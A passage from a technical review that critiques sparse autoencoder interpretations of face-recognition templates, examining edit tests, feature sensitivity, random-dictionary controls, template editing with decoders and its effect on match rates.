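| Beard removed (older men, beards) | 1.67 → 0.00 | 942 → 940 | 0.73 |
| Hair added (bald white men) | 0.47 → 0.02 | 199 → 199 | 0.75 |
| Cap removed (baseball caps) | 1.52 → 0.00 | 942 → 941 | 0.68 |
| Glasses removed (eyeglasses) | 0.17 → 0.002 | 302 → 300 | 0.88 |
| Bindi removed (bindi) | 1.73 → 0.39 | 942 → 941 | 0.58 |

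The mean activation fell from 1.12 to 0.08. The features are on different scales, so the relative drops are more informative. Activation fell by at least 96% for four features and by 77% for bindi. Template length, which is related to image quality in both encoders, barely changed, so the encoder probably did not respond to the edited images as it would to damaged photographs.

These effects are large, but the study has no control edits. The features are rare and the test photographs activate them, so almost any large change to the face might turn them off. Suppose a feature is active when a template's projection onto some direction exceeds 6, and a photograph has a projection of 7. An unrelated edit that rotated the template by 43 degrees (cosine 0.73) would on average reduce the projection to about 5.1, and the feature would turn off. To rule this out, the team could remove glasses from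 bearded men and check that the beard feature stays active. Testing all five features on all five edits would show whether each edit affects its own feature most.

Oddly, removing a bindi changed the template most, though a bindi covers far less of the face than a beard or a cap. Either the encoder relies heavily on this mark, or the editing altered other parts of the face. The similarities also vary widely, with a standard deviation of 0.21 around the mean of 0.58. If they follow a normal distribution, about 6% of the edited photographs fall below AdaFace's match threshold of 0.25. The averages support the team's statement that the encoder still recognizes the edited faces as the same people, but it may not hold for every pair.

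### Does an edit switch off only one feature?

Rot and colleagues say that L0 drops by one in most cases, and conclude that only the interpreted feature has switched off. Average L0 drops by one for two of the five edits, by two for another two, and not at all for bald white men.

More importantly, the count can stay the same even when the set of active features changes. If features 1, 2 and 3 are active before an edit and features 2, 7 and 9 are active afterwards, L0 is 3 both times. Because the JumpReLU SAE's count hardly varies from face to face, replacing one person's photograph with another's would also leave L0 almost unchanged.

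Comparing the number of active features is uninformative for a TopK SAE, because $k$ fixes that number. The 199 active features for bald white men also don't match the TopK SAE that the team selected for AdaFace, which keeps 400. They don't match a strict limit of 200 either, since counts that average 199 and cannot exceed 200 could not have the reported standard deviation of 9. FaceMINT doesn't explain the discrepancy.

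The cosine similarities show that much more than one feature changed. The decoder adds up dictionary vectors, so if only the beard feature fell from 1.67 to zero, the rebuilt template would move by 1.67 times the length of that feature's dictionary vector. Assume that this length is one. The original templates in this test have an average length of 21.8, and removing a piece of length 1.67 from such a vector can turn it by at most 4.4 degrees, whatever the direction of the piece. The cosine between the two templates would then be at least

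$$\sqrt{1-\left(\frac{1.67}{21.8}\right)^2}\approx 0.997$$

The measured cosine is 0.73, an angle of 43 degrees. The edited templates have an average length of 22.3, so by the law of cosines a typical template moved by

$$\sqrt{21.8^2+22.3^2-2\cdot 21.8\cdot 22.3\cdot 0.73}\approx 16.2$$

This is almost ten times as far as the beard feature alone would move it, so the feature accounts for about 1% of the squared distance.

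The calculation treats the averages as one typical pair, and it assumes that the SAE rebuilds the edited templates as accurately as those it trained on, where the missing part has a length of only about 0.2. Its main assumption is that the dictionary vector has unit length. FaceMINT doesn't report the length, and we can't take unit length for granted, because Todorov and colleagues, from the same group, divide each dictionary vector by its length before editing. But to account for the whole movement, the beard vector would have to be 9.7 long. Active features in this SAE have an average strength of 1.95, so if all 941 active vectors were 9.7 long and roughly perpendicular, they would add up to a vector of length 580 instead of 22.

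Many other features must therefore have changed too, in strength or by switching on or off. That is expected when a beard disappears and the chin and jaw become visible, and it doesn't make the name wrong, but it undermines the conclusion that the SAE codes are "highly disentangled". A better test would report how many features are active both before and after the edit, and how much their strengths change.

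The team also wants to know whether its interpretations correspond to factors in the encoder's decisions. The edits show that a feature responds to beards, but not how much it affects a match. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction between information a network represents and information it uses. Under the unit-length assumption, deleting the beard feature turns a template by at most 4.4 degrees, which changes its cosine with any other template by less than 0.08. The feature alone could therefore change the decision only for pairs close to the threshold.

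### Comparing the top and bottom photographs

In another test, the team compared the 256 photographs that activate each feature most with the 256 that activate it least. They estimated age with the FairFace classifier and race and gender with the DeepFace classifier, neither of which was used to find the features.

- **Infants:** FairFace put 239 of the top 256 faces in its youngest group, ages 0 to 2, and the other 17 in the next one. It put none of the bottom faces in the youngest group.
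- **Young male Asians:** DeepFace labelled 250 of the top faces as Asian and 244 as male. FairFace put all of them under 30, but also more than half of the bottom faces.
- **Older men, beards:** FairFace put every top face at 60 or above. No classifier checked for beards, but by the team's own inspection the bottom photographs included older men without beards and younger men with them, and no older men with beards.
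- **Bald white men:** DeepFace labelled 172 of the top faces as white. This is a majority, but it leaves a third of the photographs outside the name.

For features without a suitable classifier, the team used CLIP, a model that scores how well a written description fits an image. For the overweight feature, CLIP gave all the top photographs a probability above 0.8, but only two of the bottom ones. For baseball caps, 234 of the top photographs scored above 0.8, but the two groups overlapped more. For caricatures, the separation was almost complete, but FaceMINT reports that the caricatures scored below 0.2 on the probability of being caricatures, so the axis presumably shows the opposite probability. The cutoffs also differ from feature to feature (0.2, 0.7 and 0.8), and the team doesn't explain how it chose them.

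The classifiers are useful because they do not depend on the examiners' judgement. But comparing only the top and bottom photographs can't establish exactly what a feature represents. Photographs of people in baseball caps would differ from the bottom photographs even if the feature responded to any hat, or to the shadow of a brim. Photographs that nearly fit a feature's label, such as those of people in woollen hats or young Asian women, would be more informative.

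It is also unclear how the bottom photographs were chosen. A feature from the middle band is exactly zero for at least 99.9% of the dataset, so millions of photographs tie for the lowest activation. Rot and colleagues describe the bottom sets as representative of a random sample, with 196 people per set on average. But a random draw of 256 photographs from 360,000 people would show almost 256 different people. The draw would contain 32,640 pairs of photographs, and if everyone had the same number of photographs, each pair would have about a one in 360,000 chance of showing the same person. The makeup of the sets also varies too much for random draws. DeepFace classified 18 faces as Black and 153 as white in the bottom set for young male Asians, but 90 as Black and 92 as white in the bottom set for bald white men.

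The team must therefore have used some ranking to select these photographs. If they have the weakest non-zero activation, the results are evidence against the names, because the infants feature would then also be active for adults. If the team ranked photographs by the feature's input before the threshold, these are the faces least like the concept, which makes the contrast easier than one with ordinary faces.

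### How many people are behind a feature?

Rejecting features that respond to only one person still leaves features dominated by a few people. The top 256 photographs for the bindi feature show 41 people, but 92 are of the same person. The most common person appears in 106 of the top 256 photographs for dark hair and in 77 of those for older men with beards.

On average, the top sets show 144 people and the bottom sets 196. Rot and colleagues conclude that their features are slightly, but not significantly, more focused on identity than a random sample. But a paired t-test on their sixteen pairs of counts gives a p-value of about 0.02, which is significant at the usual 5% level. A true random sample would show about 256 people, which makes the gap even larger. The seven AdaFace JumpReLU features average only 86 people.

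A feature can activate on many photographs of the same person without encoding identity. Training pulls each person's templates together, so if one photograph of someone who always wears a bindi activates the feature, the others probably will too. But when one person dominates the set, it can't show whether the feature responds to the bindi or to that person's face. The bindi feature kept about a quarter of its activation after the edit, which may mean that it responds partly to the people or that the editing was imperfect. FaceMINT doesn't report how many people appear in the 62 edited photographs. If the mix of people resembled that in the top set, about 22 would show the same person, and the pairs would not be independent tests.

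Photographs of the same people without a bindi would help settle this, as would limiting each person to one photograph in the ranking. The same limit would improve the survey, because participants may find a common theme more easily when the same face appears repeatedly. The "bald white men" feature has the least repetition, with 246 people and at most three photographs of each. The team also checked other possible confounds. It found no significant difference in how far the heads were turned sideways, and saw no other pattern in background or lighting.

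### Would random features pass the same tests?

All these tests check whether a feature is interpretable, but not whether the dictionary had to be learned. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary SAEs on language models alongside versions with some parts fixed at or kept near their random starting values. In the frozen decoder version, the dictionary vectors stay random and only the rest of the SAE learns. In the soft-frozen version, each vector can move as long as its cosine with its random starting direction stays at 0.8 or above. In the frozen encoder version, the weights that determine which inputs activate each feature stay random.

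The table gives their results for BatchTopK SAEs on the language model Gemma 2 2B, with an average L0 of 160. Probing is the accuracy of predicting a concept from the single best feature, where guessing gives 0.50. Editing measures whether changing features alters one fact in the model's output without altering others.

| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
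| Share of variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

To test interpretability, one language model described 200 features from their strongest examples, and another used the descriptions to predict which texts would activate them. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88. With a frozen encoder, about 30% of features still scored above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that in a dictionary with tens of thousands of entries, some will match a concept by chance.

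However, the soft-frozen version is less random than it sounds. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that start, so training can move it well toward a real feature. The strictly frozen versions were clearly worse at reconstruction and editing. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as proof that SAEs fail.

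Chance matches should be closer for face templates than in the Gemma experiment, because face templates have fewer dimensions. Among 65,536 random directions in 512 dimensions, the one closest to a given attribute direction typically has a cosine of about 0.19 with it. With the Gemma experiment's 73,728 features and 2,304 dimensions, that cosine is about 0.09. A direction with no special role can also produce a coherent set of photographs, as the earlier discussion of rotated axes showed.

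FaceMINT's team could run this control easily, since its SAEs are quick to train. Examiners would see photographs for features from trained and frozen SAEs in random order, without knowing which type each came from, and the team would report the share of features they could name in each group. A clear gap would be strong evidence that the trained SAE had learned something about faces. The sixteen examples cannot provide this evidence, however convincing each looks, because they do not show what share of features could be named.

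Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with widely varying frequencies. All four SAE types explained about 71% of the variation, but TopK recovered only 43% of the true features, and JumpReLU, BatchTopK and a fourth design recovered 7% to 9%. Almost all of the recovered features were among the most frequent. Rot and colleagues took most of their named AdaFace features from a JumpReLU SAE and searched only among rare features, which these SAEs recovered worst. Artificial data may not resemble face templates, but the result is a reason not to assume that a rare feature with a clear name corresponds to a unit of the encoder's own representation.

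### How many faces does a feature miss?

A feature may not activate for most people in baseball caps, even if every photograph that does activate it shows a baseball cap. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested for this problem in language models in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They gave a language model texts that activated a feature, had it write ten similar texts, and counted how many of these also activated the feature. In an SAE with about a million features, 1,347 of the features they tested had interpretability scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 activated on half of the new texts or fewer, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer.

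In a blind comparison, people rated 79% of the new texts that failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the real examples, close to the 83% for texts that did activate it. Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. Tian and colleagues left out rare features, which they could not test reliably, so these averages may not apply to features as rare as FaceMINT's.

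The sampling band limits the sensitivity of face features, because a feature from the band is active for at most 0.1% of photographs. If, for illustration, 5% of the people in Glint360K wear glasses in their photographs and a third have dark hair, a feature from the band can respond to at most 2% of those with glasses or 0.3% of those with dark hair. The same limit applies to any common property. The "eyeglasses" feature must therefore respond to only a small group of faces with glasses, perhaps those with a particular frame or with certain other properties. The limit matters less for rare properties such as a bindi.

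Todorov and colleagues come closer to measuring sensitivity by comparing how often a feature is active in photographs with and without a concept, although they use the highest- and lowest-ranked photographs for each concept instead of a random sample. For FaceMINT's features, one could label a random sample of photographs for glasses or caps and report how many of the photographs with each item activate the corresponding feature. One could also reverse the edit study by adding caps to photographs of bare-headed people and checking whether the cap feature activates. So far the study has only removed properties from photographs in which the feature was already active, so it can't detect faces that the feature misses.

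## Editing templates along sparse features

Whereas Rot and colleagues started with a feature and looked for a name, Todorov and colleagues start with a phrase in SCOUT, such as "bald", and search the dictionary for a matching feature. They then add that feature's dictionary vector to templates and check whether the faces become bald. They call this open-vocabulary editing because the phrase does not have to come from a fixed list of labelled attributes.

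SCOUT has four stages. The first trains the SAE described earlier, which has 8,192 features, 32 of them active for an average face. The second finds features for the phrase. The third uses a decoder to turn templates into pictures. The fourth moves templates along the chosen feature and measures the effect. Training the decoder takes about a day per encoder, after which each new phrase takes less than five minutes on one graphics card.

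### From a phrase to a feature

The search uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a description fits an image. For "bald", the team wrote three prompts that describe the concept ("bald person", "hairless head", "visible scalp") and three that describe its absence ("thick hair", "voluminous hair", "hair parting"). The program uses these prompts to compute a confidence score between 0 and 1 for the photographs in Glint360K. The 1,024 highest-scoring photographs form the positive set, and the 1,024 lowest-scoring form the negative set. An attribute classifier can supply the scores instead, but only for attributes it was trained on.

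For each feature $n$ and concept $c$, the program computes the share of positive photographs that activate the feature, $r_n^+(c)$, and the share of negative photographs that do, $r_n^-(c)$. The difference is the feature's selectivity:

$$S_n(c)=r_n^+(c)-r_n^-(c)$$

A feature that is active for 75% of the positive set and 3% of the negative set has a selectivity of 0.72. The program keeps the ten features with the highest selectivity and checks each one in the opposite direction. It collects the set $T_n$ of the 10,000 photographs that activate the feature most, with at most one per person, and computes the concept agreement:

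$$A_n(c)=\frac{1}{|T_n|}\sum_{I\in T_n}\mathbb{1}\left[s_c(I)>\tfrac12\right]$$

Here $s_c(I)$ is the CLIP score of photograph $I$. The check excludes features with an agreement below 80%. It is needed because a feature for old men, for example, might be active for many bald faces and few faces with voluminous hair. Its agreement would be lower, since many old men have hair.

Every encoder has a "bald" feature that passes, with agreement of 92% for SWIN-T and at least 99.9% for the other three. The 10,000 photographs show 10,000 different people, so a few individuals can't dominate the result the way they did for FaceMINT's bindi feature. Selectivity also gives some evidence about sensitivity. The ADA-iR50 feature has a selectivity of 0.72, so it must be active for at least 72% of the positive set. The "smiling" feature chosen for ARC-iR100 has a selectivity of only 0.25. If it is rarely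 active for unsmiling faces, as is probably the case given that an average SCOUT feature is active for 0.4% of photographs, it is inactive for about three quarters of even the clearest smiles.

The positive set may be less varied than its size suggests. Todorov and colleagues mention a limit of one photograph per person for the agreement check, but not for the positive set. At about 47 photographs per person, 1,024 photographs could show as few as 22 people.

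Agreement also has no chance level to compare against. All three negative prompts for "bald" describe plentiful hair, so a man with a crew cut may well score above one half. If half of all faces scored that high, a feature unrelated to hair would reach 50% agreement, and a feature for middle-aged men might pass the 80% threshold. Reporting the agreement of randomly chosen features would show how demanding the threshold is.

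The search also works for phrases outside the usual attribute lists. Todorov and colleagues found features for "long red hair" in SWIN-T, "singing" in ADA-ViT, "forehead dot" in ADA-iR50 and "animated faces" in ARC-iR100, with agreement between 81% and 90%. The forehead dot feature resembles the bindi feature that Rot and colleagues found in ADA-iR50 using an SAE with very different settings.

A phrase can pass the program's check without being the best name for the feature, because the program doesn't compare it with alternatives. For example, the "singing" feature might respond to a microphone in front of the mouth, in which case "microphone" would fit better. The team also doesn't report how many phrases it tried without finding a feature.

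### Moving the template

SCOUT scales all templates to length one. To edit a template $x$, the program takes the feature's dictionary vector, scales it to length one as well ($\tilde d_n$), adds it with strength $\alpha$ and rescales the sum:

$$x'(\alpha)=\frac{x+\alpha\,\tilde d_n}{\|x+\alpha\,\tilde d_n\|}$$

Todorov and colleagues measure how far the template has moved by its template similarity, $\theta_c(\alpha)=\cos(x'(\alpha),x)$. In 512 dimensions, a dictionary vector is usually almost perpendicular to a given template. By Pythagoras, the sum then has length $\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$, and its component along $x$ is still 1, so

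$$\theta_c(\alpha)\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}}$$

The calculated cosine similarity between the original and edited templates is 0.98 at strength 0.2, 0.93 at strength 0.4 and 0.71 at strength 1, where the template has turned by 45 degrees. For the team's "bald" edit, the measured values at strength 0.4 are between 0.925 and 0.930 for all four encoders.

Template similarity therefore depends almost entirely on the chosen strength. Adding a random vector at strength 0.4 would also leave a cosine of about 0.93, so the high similarities that the team reports for the "bald" edit are not evidence about the feature itself. The amount of visible change at a given strength can distinguish a good feature from a random vector.

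A strength of 0.4 is also large compared with what features normally contribute. For ADA-iR50, about 32 active features together reproduce 60% of the template's squared length. If they contributed equally and in perpendicular directions, each contribution would have a length of $\sqrt{0.60/32}\approx0.14$. The "bald" edit at strength 0.4 adds about three times that length, and an edit at strength 1 about seven times. Real contributions are unequal, and the strongest may come closer to 0.4, but some edited templates probably lie outside the range that photographs produce. One could check this by comparing $\alpha$ with the feature's strongest activations on real photographs.

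The method is designed to add properties. A negative $\alpha$ moves the template away from the dictionary vector, but Todorov and colleagues do not assume that this produces the opposite property. An SAE's code values are never negative, so the reverse direction acquires no meaning of its own during training, and subtracting the "bald" vector does not necessarily add hair.

### Turning edited templates into pictures

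SCOUT shows the effect of an edit through template inversion, in which a separately trained decoder generates a face from a template. Its main decoder comes from *Deep Face Decoder* (Križaj, Plesh and colleagues, 2024). The decoder learns to reproduce a photograph from its template by reducing differences in pixel values, edges and the inner activations of a face network. Križaj and colleagues deliberately left out adversarial training, which makes generated pictures look more realistic but can distort them in misleading ways.

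A decoded picture can contain things that were not in the photograph. When Križaj and colleagues covered the eyes in a photograph with a plain block, the decoded face wore glasses. When they covered the mouth, the decoded face usually had an open or smiling mouth. They attribute this to the encoder, which they think maps unusual images to the templates of ordinary faces. The decoder may also contribute, because it was trained on ordinary photographs. If a "gray beard" vector is added to a template, the decoder might also draw wrinkles, because the two usually occur together.

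The other decoder is much more realistic. In *Arc2Face*, Paraperas Papantoniou, Lattas and colleagues (2024) adapted Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image generator, to work from ArcFace templates alone. Every prompt is "photo of a … person", with the template in place of the missing word. They trained the model first on about 21 million photographs of a million people from WebFace42M, enlarged and sharpened with a restoration network, and then on two smaller collections of high-quality portraits. More of the detail in its pictures must come from the generator, because a template doesn't specify individual strands of hair.

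To measure the visible effect, Todorov and colleagues decode the template before and after the edit and compute the attribute gain:

$$\Delta_c(\alpha)=s_c^{\text{eval}}(I'(\alpha))-s_c^{\text{eval}}(I'(0))$$

Here $I'(\alpha)$ is the decoded picture at strength $\alpha$, and $s_c^{\text{eval}}$ is again a CLIP score. Comparing two decoded pictures, rather than a decoded picture and the original photograph, removes the effect of changes that the decoder makes to every face. The score uses five positive and five negative prompts that were not used to choose the feature. The team averages over all 100 ways of picking three of each, so the result doesn't depend on one choice of prompts.

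The table shows the results for "bald", with gains averaged over 100 photographs from LFW.

| Encoder | Gain at strength 0.4 | Gain at strength 0.2 | Selectivity of the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADA-iR50 | 0.527 | 0.200 | 0.72 |
| ARC-iR100 | 0.495 | 0.197 | 0.57 |
| ADA-ViT | 0.487 | 0.107 | 0.79 |
| SWIN-T | 0.283 | 0.042 | 0.59 |

The edit works for all four encoders, but the gain isn't proportional to the strength. Doubling the strength for SWIN-T multiplies the average gain by almost seven, and in the example photograph the gain rises from 0.024 to 0.734. CLIP's score may change abruptly once the hairline disappears, so a gain of 0.5 doesn't mean half the hair is gone. Each encoder also has its own decoder, so the weaker result for SWIN-T could come from either the feature or the decoder.

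CLIP both selects the feature and scores the edit, so its associations could bias both steps. The separate prompts guard against a feature that fits only certain words, but not against this bias. If CLIP gives older men higher baldness scores, it may select a feature for older men and then score the edit higher because the face looks older. Human judges or a classifier trained on labelled faces, like those Rot and colleagues used, would provide a more independent score.

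Scoring each edit on other attributes would also help. If the "bald" edit also makes faces look older or more masculine, the feature is less selective than it appears when only baldness is scored. Adding randomly chosen dictionary vectors at the same strength, as a control, would show how much of the baldness gain comes from disturbing the template in any direction.

### Do two decoders agree?

Todorov and colleagues made four more edits and decoded each edited template with both Deep Face Decoder and Arc2Face, to check that the effects do not come from one decoder. They used only ARC-iR100 because Arc2Face requires ArcFace templates. The last column gives each decoder's gain for one example face per edit.

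| Concept | Selectivity | Agreement | Strength | Gains with the two decoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 0.249 | 83.9% | 0.2 | 0.320 and 0.943 |
| Overweight | 0.554 | 89.5% | 0.4 | 0.277 and 0.436 |
| Gray beard | 0.468 | 80.0% | 0.6 | 0.805 and 0.682 |
| Sunglasses | 0.356 | 89.5% | 0.3 | 0.359 and 0.273 |

Averaged over 100 faces, the gains were positive for all four concepts with both decoders, although their sizes differed. The decoders have different designs and were trained separately, so an error peculiar to one of them is unlikely to explain the gains. But both learned from photographs of real people, in which gray beards belong mostly to older men, so both could still be adding the same correlated traits.

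Križaj and colleagues tested a different kind of template edit without relying on decoded pictures. They fitted a linear map that converts the template of a rotated, shifted or rescaled photograph into the template of the original. When they shrank one photograph in each LFW pair to half its size, a ResNet-50 had a false non-match rate of 11.1% at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. Applying the map to the shrunken photograph's template reduced the false non-match rate to 6.0%.

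One could test SCOUT's features in a similar way, using photographs of the same person with and without sunglasses. Adding the "sunglasses" vector to the template without sunglasses should move it closer to the other template than adding a random vector would, if the feature is good. This test would need neither CLIP nor a decoder.

### What an edit does to matching

For many uses, the edited template must still match other photographs of the same person. Todorov and colleagues tested this on pairs of photographs from LFW, a dataset that Huang, Mattar and colleagues (2008) designed for the task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person. For each pair and each direction in the SAE's dictionary, the team edited one template at strength 1 and left the other unchanged. They used unedited different-person pairs to set the threshold at an FMR of 1 in 100, then kept it fixed.

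| Encoder | FNMR before editing | Average over directions | Worst direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADA-iR50 | 0.33% | 0.43% | 0.67% |
| ADA-ViT | 0.23% | 0.41% | 0.73% |
| SWIN-T | 0.20% | 0.41% | 0.67% |
| ARC-iR100 | 0.27% | 0.42% | 0.63% |

The rate of wrong rejections rises most for ADA-ViT, by 0.50 percentage points, or about 15 of the 3,000 same-person pairs in LFW's standard test. This result is stronger than a few chosen examples would be because it covers every direction, at more than twice the strength of the "bald" edit above.

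But the threshold is lenient. It allows an FMR a hundred times higher than the limit in NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025). The guidelines require a biometric system to have an FMR of 1 in 10,000 or better for every demographic group, and recommend an FNMR below 5%.

The geometry shows why this matters. Let $y$ be the unedited template in a pair, and suppose that the dictionary vector is perpendicular to $x$. The similarity after the edit is

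$$x'\cdot y=\frac{x\cdot y+\alpha\,\tilde d_n\cdot y}{\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}}$$

If the vector is also perpendicular to $y$, an edit at strength 1 leaves every pair with 71% of its original similarity. Suppose the similarities of different-person pairs follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 0.06. The threshold is then about 0.14 for an FMR of 1 in 100, 0.22 for 1 in 10,000 and 0.29 for 1 in a million. To remain a match after the edit, a same-person pair must start at or above about 0.20, 0.32 or 0.40 respectively. Few LFW pairs are likely to start below 0.20, but pairs with poor lighting or a large age gap could easily start below 0.40.

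LFW is too small to test an FMR as low as 1 in 10,000, which corresponds to less than one false match among the 3,000 different-person pairs in its standard test. A larger benchmark such as IJB-C would allow stricter thresholds. According to the Labeled Faces in the Wild home page, many groups are not well represented in the dataset, so a low average FNMR might hide larger effects for some of them. The overlap between LFW and MS1MV2 probably also makes the two encoders trained on MS1MV2 look better than they are.

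The test also leaves out false matches. Adding the "bald" vector to one person's template moves it closer to the templates of other bald people. Suppose two strangers have a similarity of 0.05, and only the first stranger's template is edited. If the second stranger's template has a cosine of 0.35 with the "bald" vector, the formula at strength 1 gives $(0.05+0.35)/\sqrt2\approx0.28$, which would be a false match at the 1-in-10,000 threshold in this example. For strangers without the feature, the edit usually brings the similarity closer to zero. The overall FMR might therefore hardly change, even if false matches became much more common among bald people.

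Editing both templates is riskier. If the vector is perpendicular to both, their similarity becomes

$$x'\cdot y'=\frac{x\cdot y+\alpha^2}{1+\alpha^2}$$

If two strangers' templates start with a cosine similarity of zero, adding the same vector to both raises it to 0.26 at strength 0.6 and to 0.5 at strength 1. Both values exceed AdaFace's match threshold of about 0.25, so the edited strangers would match. Todorov and colleagues plan to generate synthetic data with such edits. If they added the same vector to many people's templates, they would have to check that the people remained distinguishable. Reporting the FMR after editing one template and after editing both would reveal these problems.

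### Comparison with editing the picture

The usual way to obtain an edited template is to edit the photograph and run it through the encoder again. Todorov and colleagues compare SCOUT with two methods of this kind, StyleCLIP and W+ Adapter. Both convert a photograph into an image generator's internal code, change the code and generate a new picture. The comparison uses 100 CelebA-HQ portraits per concept and all four encoders. Each cell gives the attribute gain followed by the template similarity.

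| Concept | SCOUT | StyleCLIP | W+ Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bald | 0.92, 0.91 | 0.96, 0.49 | 0.88, 0.55 |
| Smiling | 0.84, 0.86 | 0.92, 0.63 | 0.96, 0.47 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.93, 0.90 | 0.93, 0.71 | 0.96, 0.66 |
| East Asian | 0.53, 0.76 | 0.71, 0.12 | 0.69, 0.46 |

For the first three concepts, SCOUT reaches gains close to those of the other methods while moving the template much less. But each gain is the highest that at least 10% of the portrait-encoder combinations reached, not an average over all faces, and the similarity is averaged only over the combinations that reached it. With 400 combinations, a cell can include as few as 40, and different methods may have succeeded on different faces.

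For "East Asian", SCOUT's gain is clearly smaller. The similarity of 0.76 corresponds to a strength of about 0.86, nearly twice the 0.46 behind the "bald" result, so even a large movement along this one vector produces a limited change. StyleCLIP's gain is larger, but its similarity of 0.12 is below AdaFace's match threshold, so the edited face would no longer pass as the same person. There is also no reference for how far such an edit should move the template, because someone can be photographed with and without glasses but not with different ancestry.

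The way similarity is measured differs across the three methods. For StyleCLIP and W+ Adapter, the starting point is the picture regenerated from the unedited code, so any damage from the initial conversion does not count against them. The team rightly notes that this favours the two image editors. But SCOUT also has an advantage, because its similarity is computed directly from the edited template, without passing a picture through the encoder.

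That advantage may be large, because a real change in appearance moves a template in many directions. When Rot and colleagues added hair to photographs of bald men, the average similarity between the original and edited templates was 0.75. When they removed glasses, it was 0.88. The comparison is rough, because these edits went in the opposite direction and used only one encoder each. It suggests that SCOUT's 0.90 for glasses is realistic, but that its 0.91 for baldness is too high and the image editors' 0.49 and 0.55 are too low. A higher similarity is therefore not always better for predicting the template a person would have after going bald. Decoding SCOUT's edited templates into images and running those through the encoder would allow a fairer comparison, but Todorov and colleagues did not do this.

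### Would a simpler direction work as well?

The same positive and negative photographs could provide an editing direction without any SAE. A difference-of-means direction is the average template of the positive set minus that of the negative set:

$$v_c=\frac{1}{|D_c^+|}\sum_{I\in D_c^+}x(I)-\frac{1}{|D_c^-|}\sum_{I\in D_c^-}x(I)$$

Todorov and colleagues do not compare their features with this baseline. Their results show that a dictionary vector can make faces look bald, but not that learning the dictionary was necessary.

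A known weakness of the difference of means is that it includes every other difference between the two sets. If 95% of the bald faces and 20% of the faces with voluminous hair were men, $v_c$ would contain about three quarters of the average difference between men's and women's templates. Adding it would make women look more masculine as well as bald. A sparse feature might avoid this, but it could also combine traits, as FaceMINT's "bald white men" feature seems to.

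*SwordBench* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of overlap for 39 CelebA attributes in general vision models rather than face encoders. For each attribute, it recorded the highest cosine between that attribute's direction and any other's. With DINOv2, this averaged 0.82 for difference-of-means directions, 0.64 for a method that combines 16 SAE features, and 0.17 for a linear support vector machine (SVM), which finds the direction that best separates faces with the attribute from faces without it. Removing each direction from the representations of faces without the attribute changed a classifier's accuracy at recognizing gender by about 15 percentage points with the difference of means, 0.4 with the SAE features and 0.02 with the SVM. An SVM trained on labelled templates would therefore be a more demanding baseline for SCOUT than the difference of means.

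Results for SAEs are also mixed in language models. *AxBench* (2025) found that simple baselines steered a model's output better than SAE features did. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly rebut this. When they chose features by how well their activations matched labelled texts, the features steered almost as well as a light form of fine-tuning, though not as well as prompting. They favoured features that were active for most examples of a label and for little else, much as SCOUT does with its selectivity and agreement measures. Their result supports searching for a suitable feature instead of relying on the names features already have.

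Even a successful edit may not identify the direction that a network uses for a concept. *SAEdit* (2025) edits generated pictures by changing the text representation that guides the generator. It compares the SAE codes of prompts with and without a property and keeps the features that differ most. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) derives editing directions without an SAE, and for "smile" the cosine between its direction and SAEdit's was close to zero. If face templates behave similarly, a vector almost perpendicular to the "bald" vector might make a decoded face bald equally well.

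## Other ways of finding attributes in templates, and whether they agree

Researchers were looking for attributes in face templates before anyone trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on them. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled examples to predict an attribute, such as glasses, from the template alone. If it succeeds on people who were not in the training examples, the template contains information about glasses. Other researchers have searched for directions without an SAE or measured how templates are arranged. These methods rest on different assumptions from SAEs, so their results are a useful check on SAE features.

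### Predicting attributes from the template

While Diniz and Schwartz looked for attributes layer by layer, Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues concentrated on the finished template in *Beyond Identity* (2020). They tested templates from ArcFace and from FaceNet, an older encoder with 128 numbers per template, for 113 attributes, 40 from CelebA and 73 from LFW. Their probe was a neural network with a separate branch for each attribute. They trained it on 70% of the people and tested it on the other 30%.

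The reported score is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on faces with and without the attribute, so guessing scores 50% even for rare attributes. An attribute counts as easily predictable if the score exceeds 90%, and as predictable if it exceeds 90% only on the half of predictions the probe was most confident in. By this standard, 39 attributes were easily predictable, 35 were predictable and 39 were neither.

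On CelebA, the probe predicted sex from ArcFace templates with 98.4% accuracy, baldness with 94.0%, hats with 92.8% and glasses with 90.6%. It reached only 71.7% for smiling, 68.2% for blur and 60.7% for narrow eyes. Terhörst and colleagues were surprised that hair, beards and accessories were easier to predict than the shape of the face, eyes and nose, which seem more useful for recognition.

The categories mostly reflect the results for FaceNet. The LFW attribute "Asian", for example, counts as easily predictable, although the probe scored 95.5% with FaceNet and only 66.2% with ArcFace. A shortage of data may explain part of this gap, since cleaning removed about half of the LFW labels. Terhörst and colleagues point out that a failed probe does not prove that the information is absent.

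A probe's high accuracy can also be misleading. This probe predicted neckties from ArcFace templates with 82.1% accuracy, although an aligned face crop shows little of the neck. Suppose that everyone with a tie is a man, and that 60% of the people without one are women. A probe that used only sex, answering "tie" for every man, would then be right about everyone with a tie and 60% of the rest, giving it a balanced accuracy of 80%.

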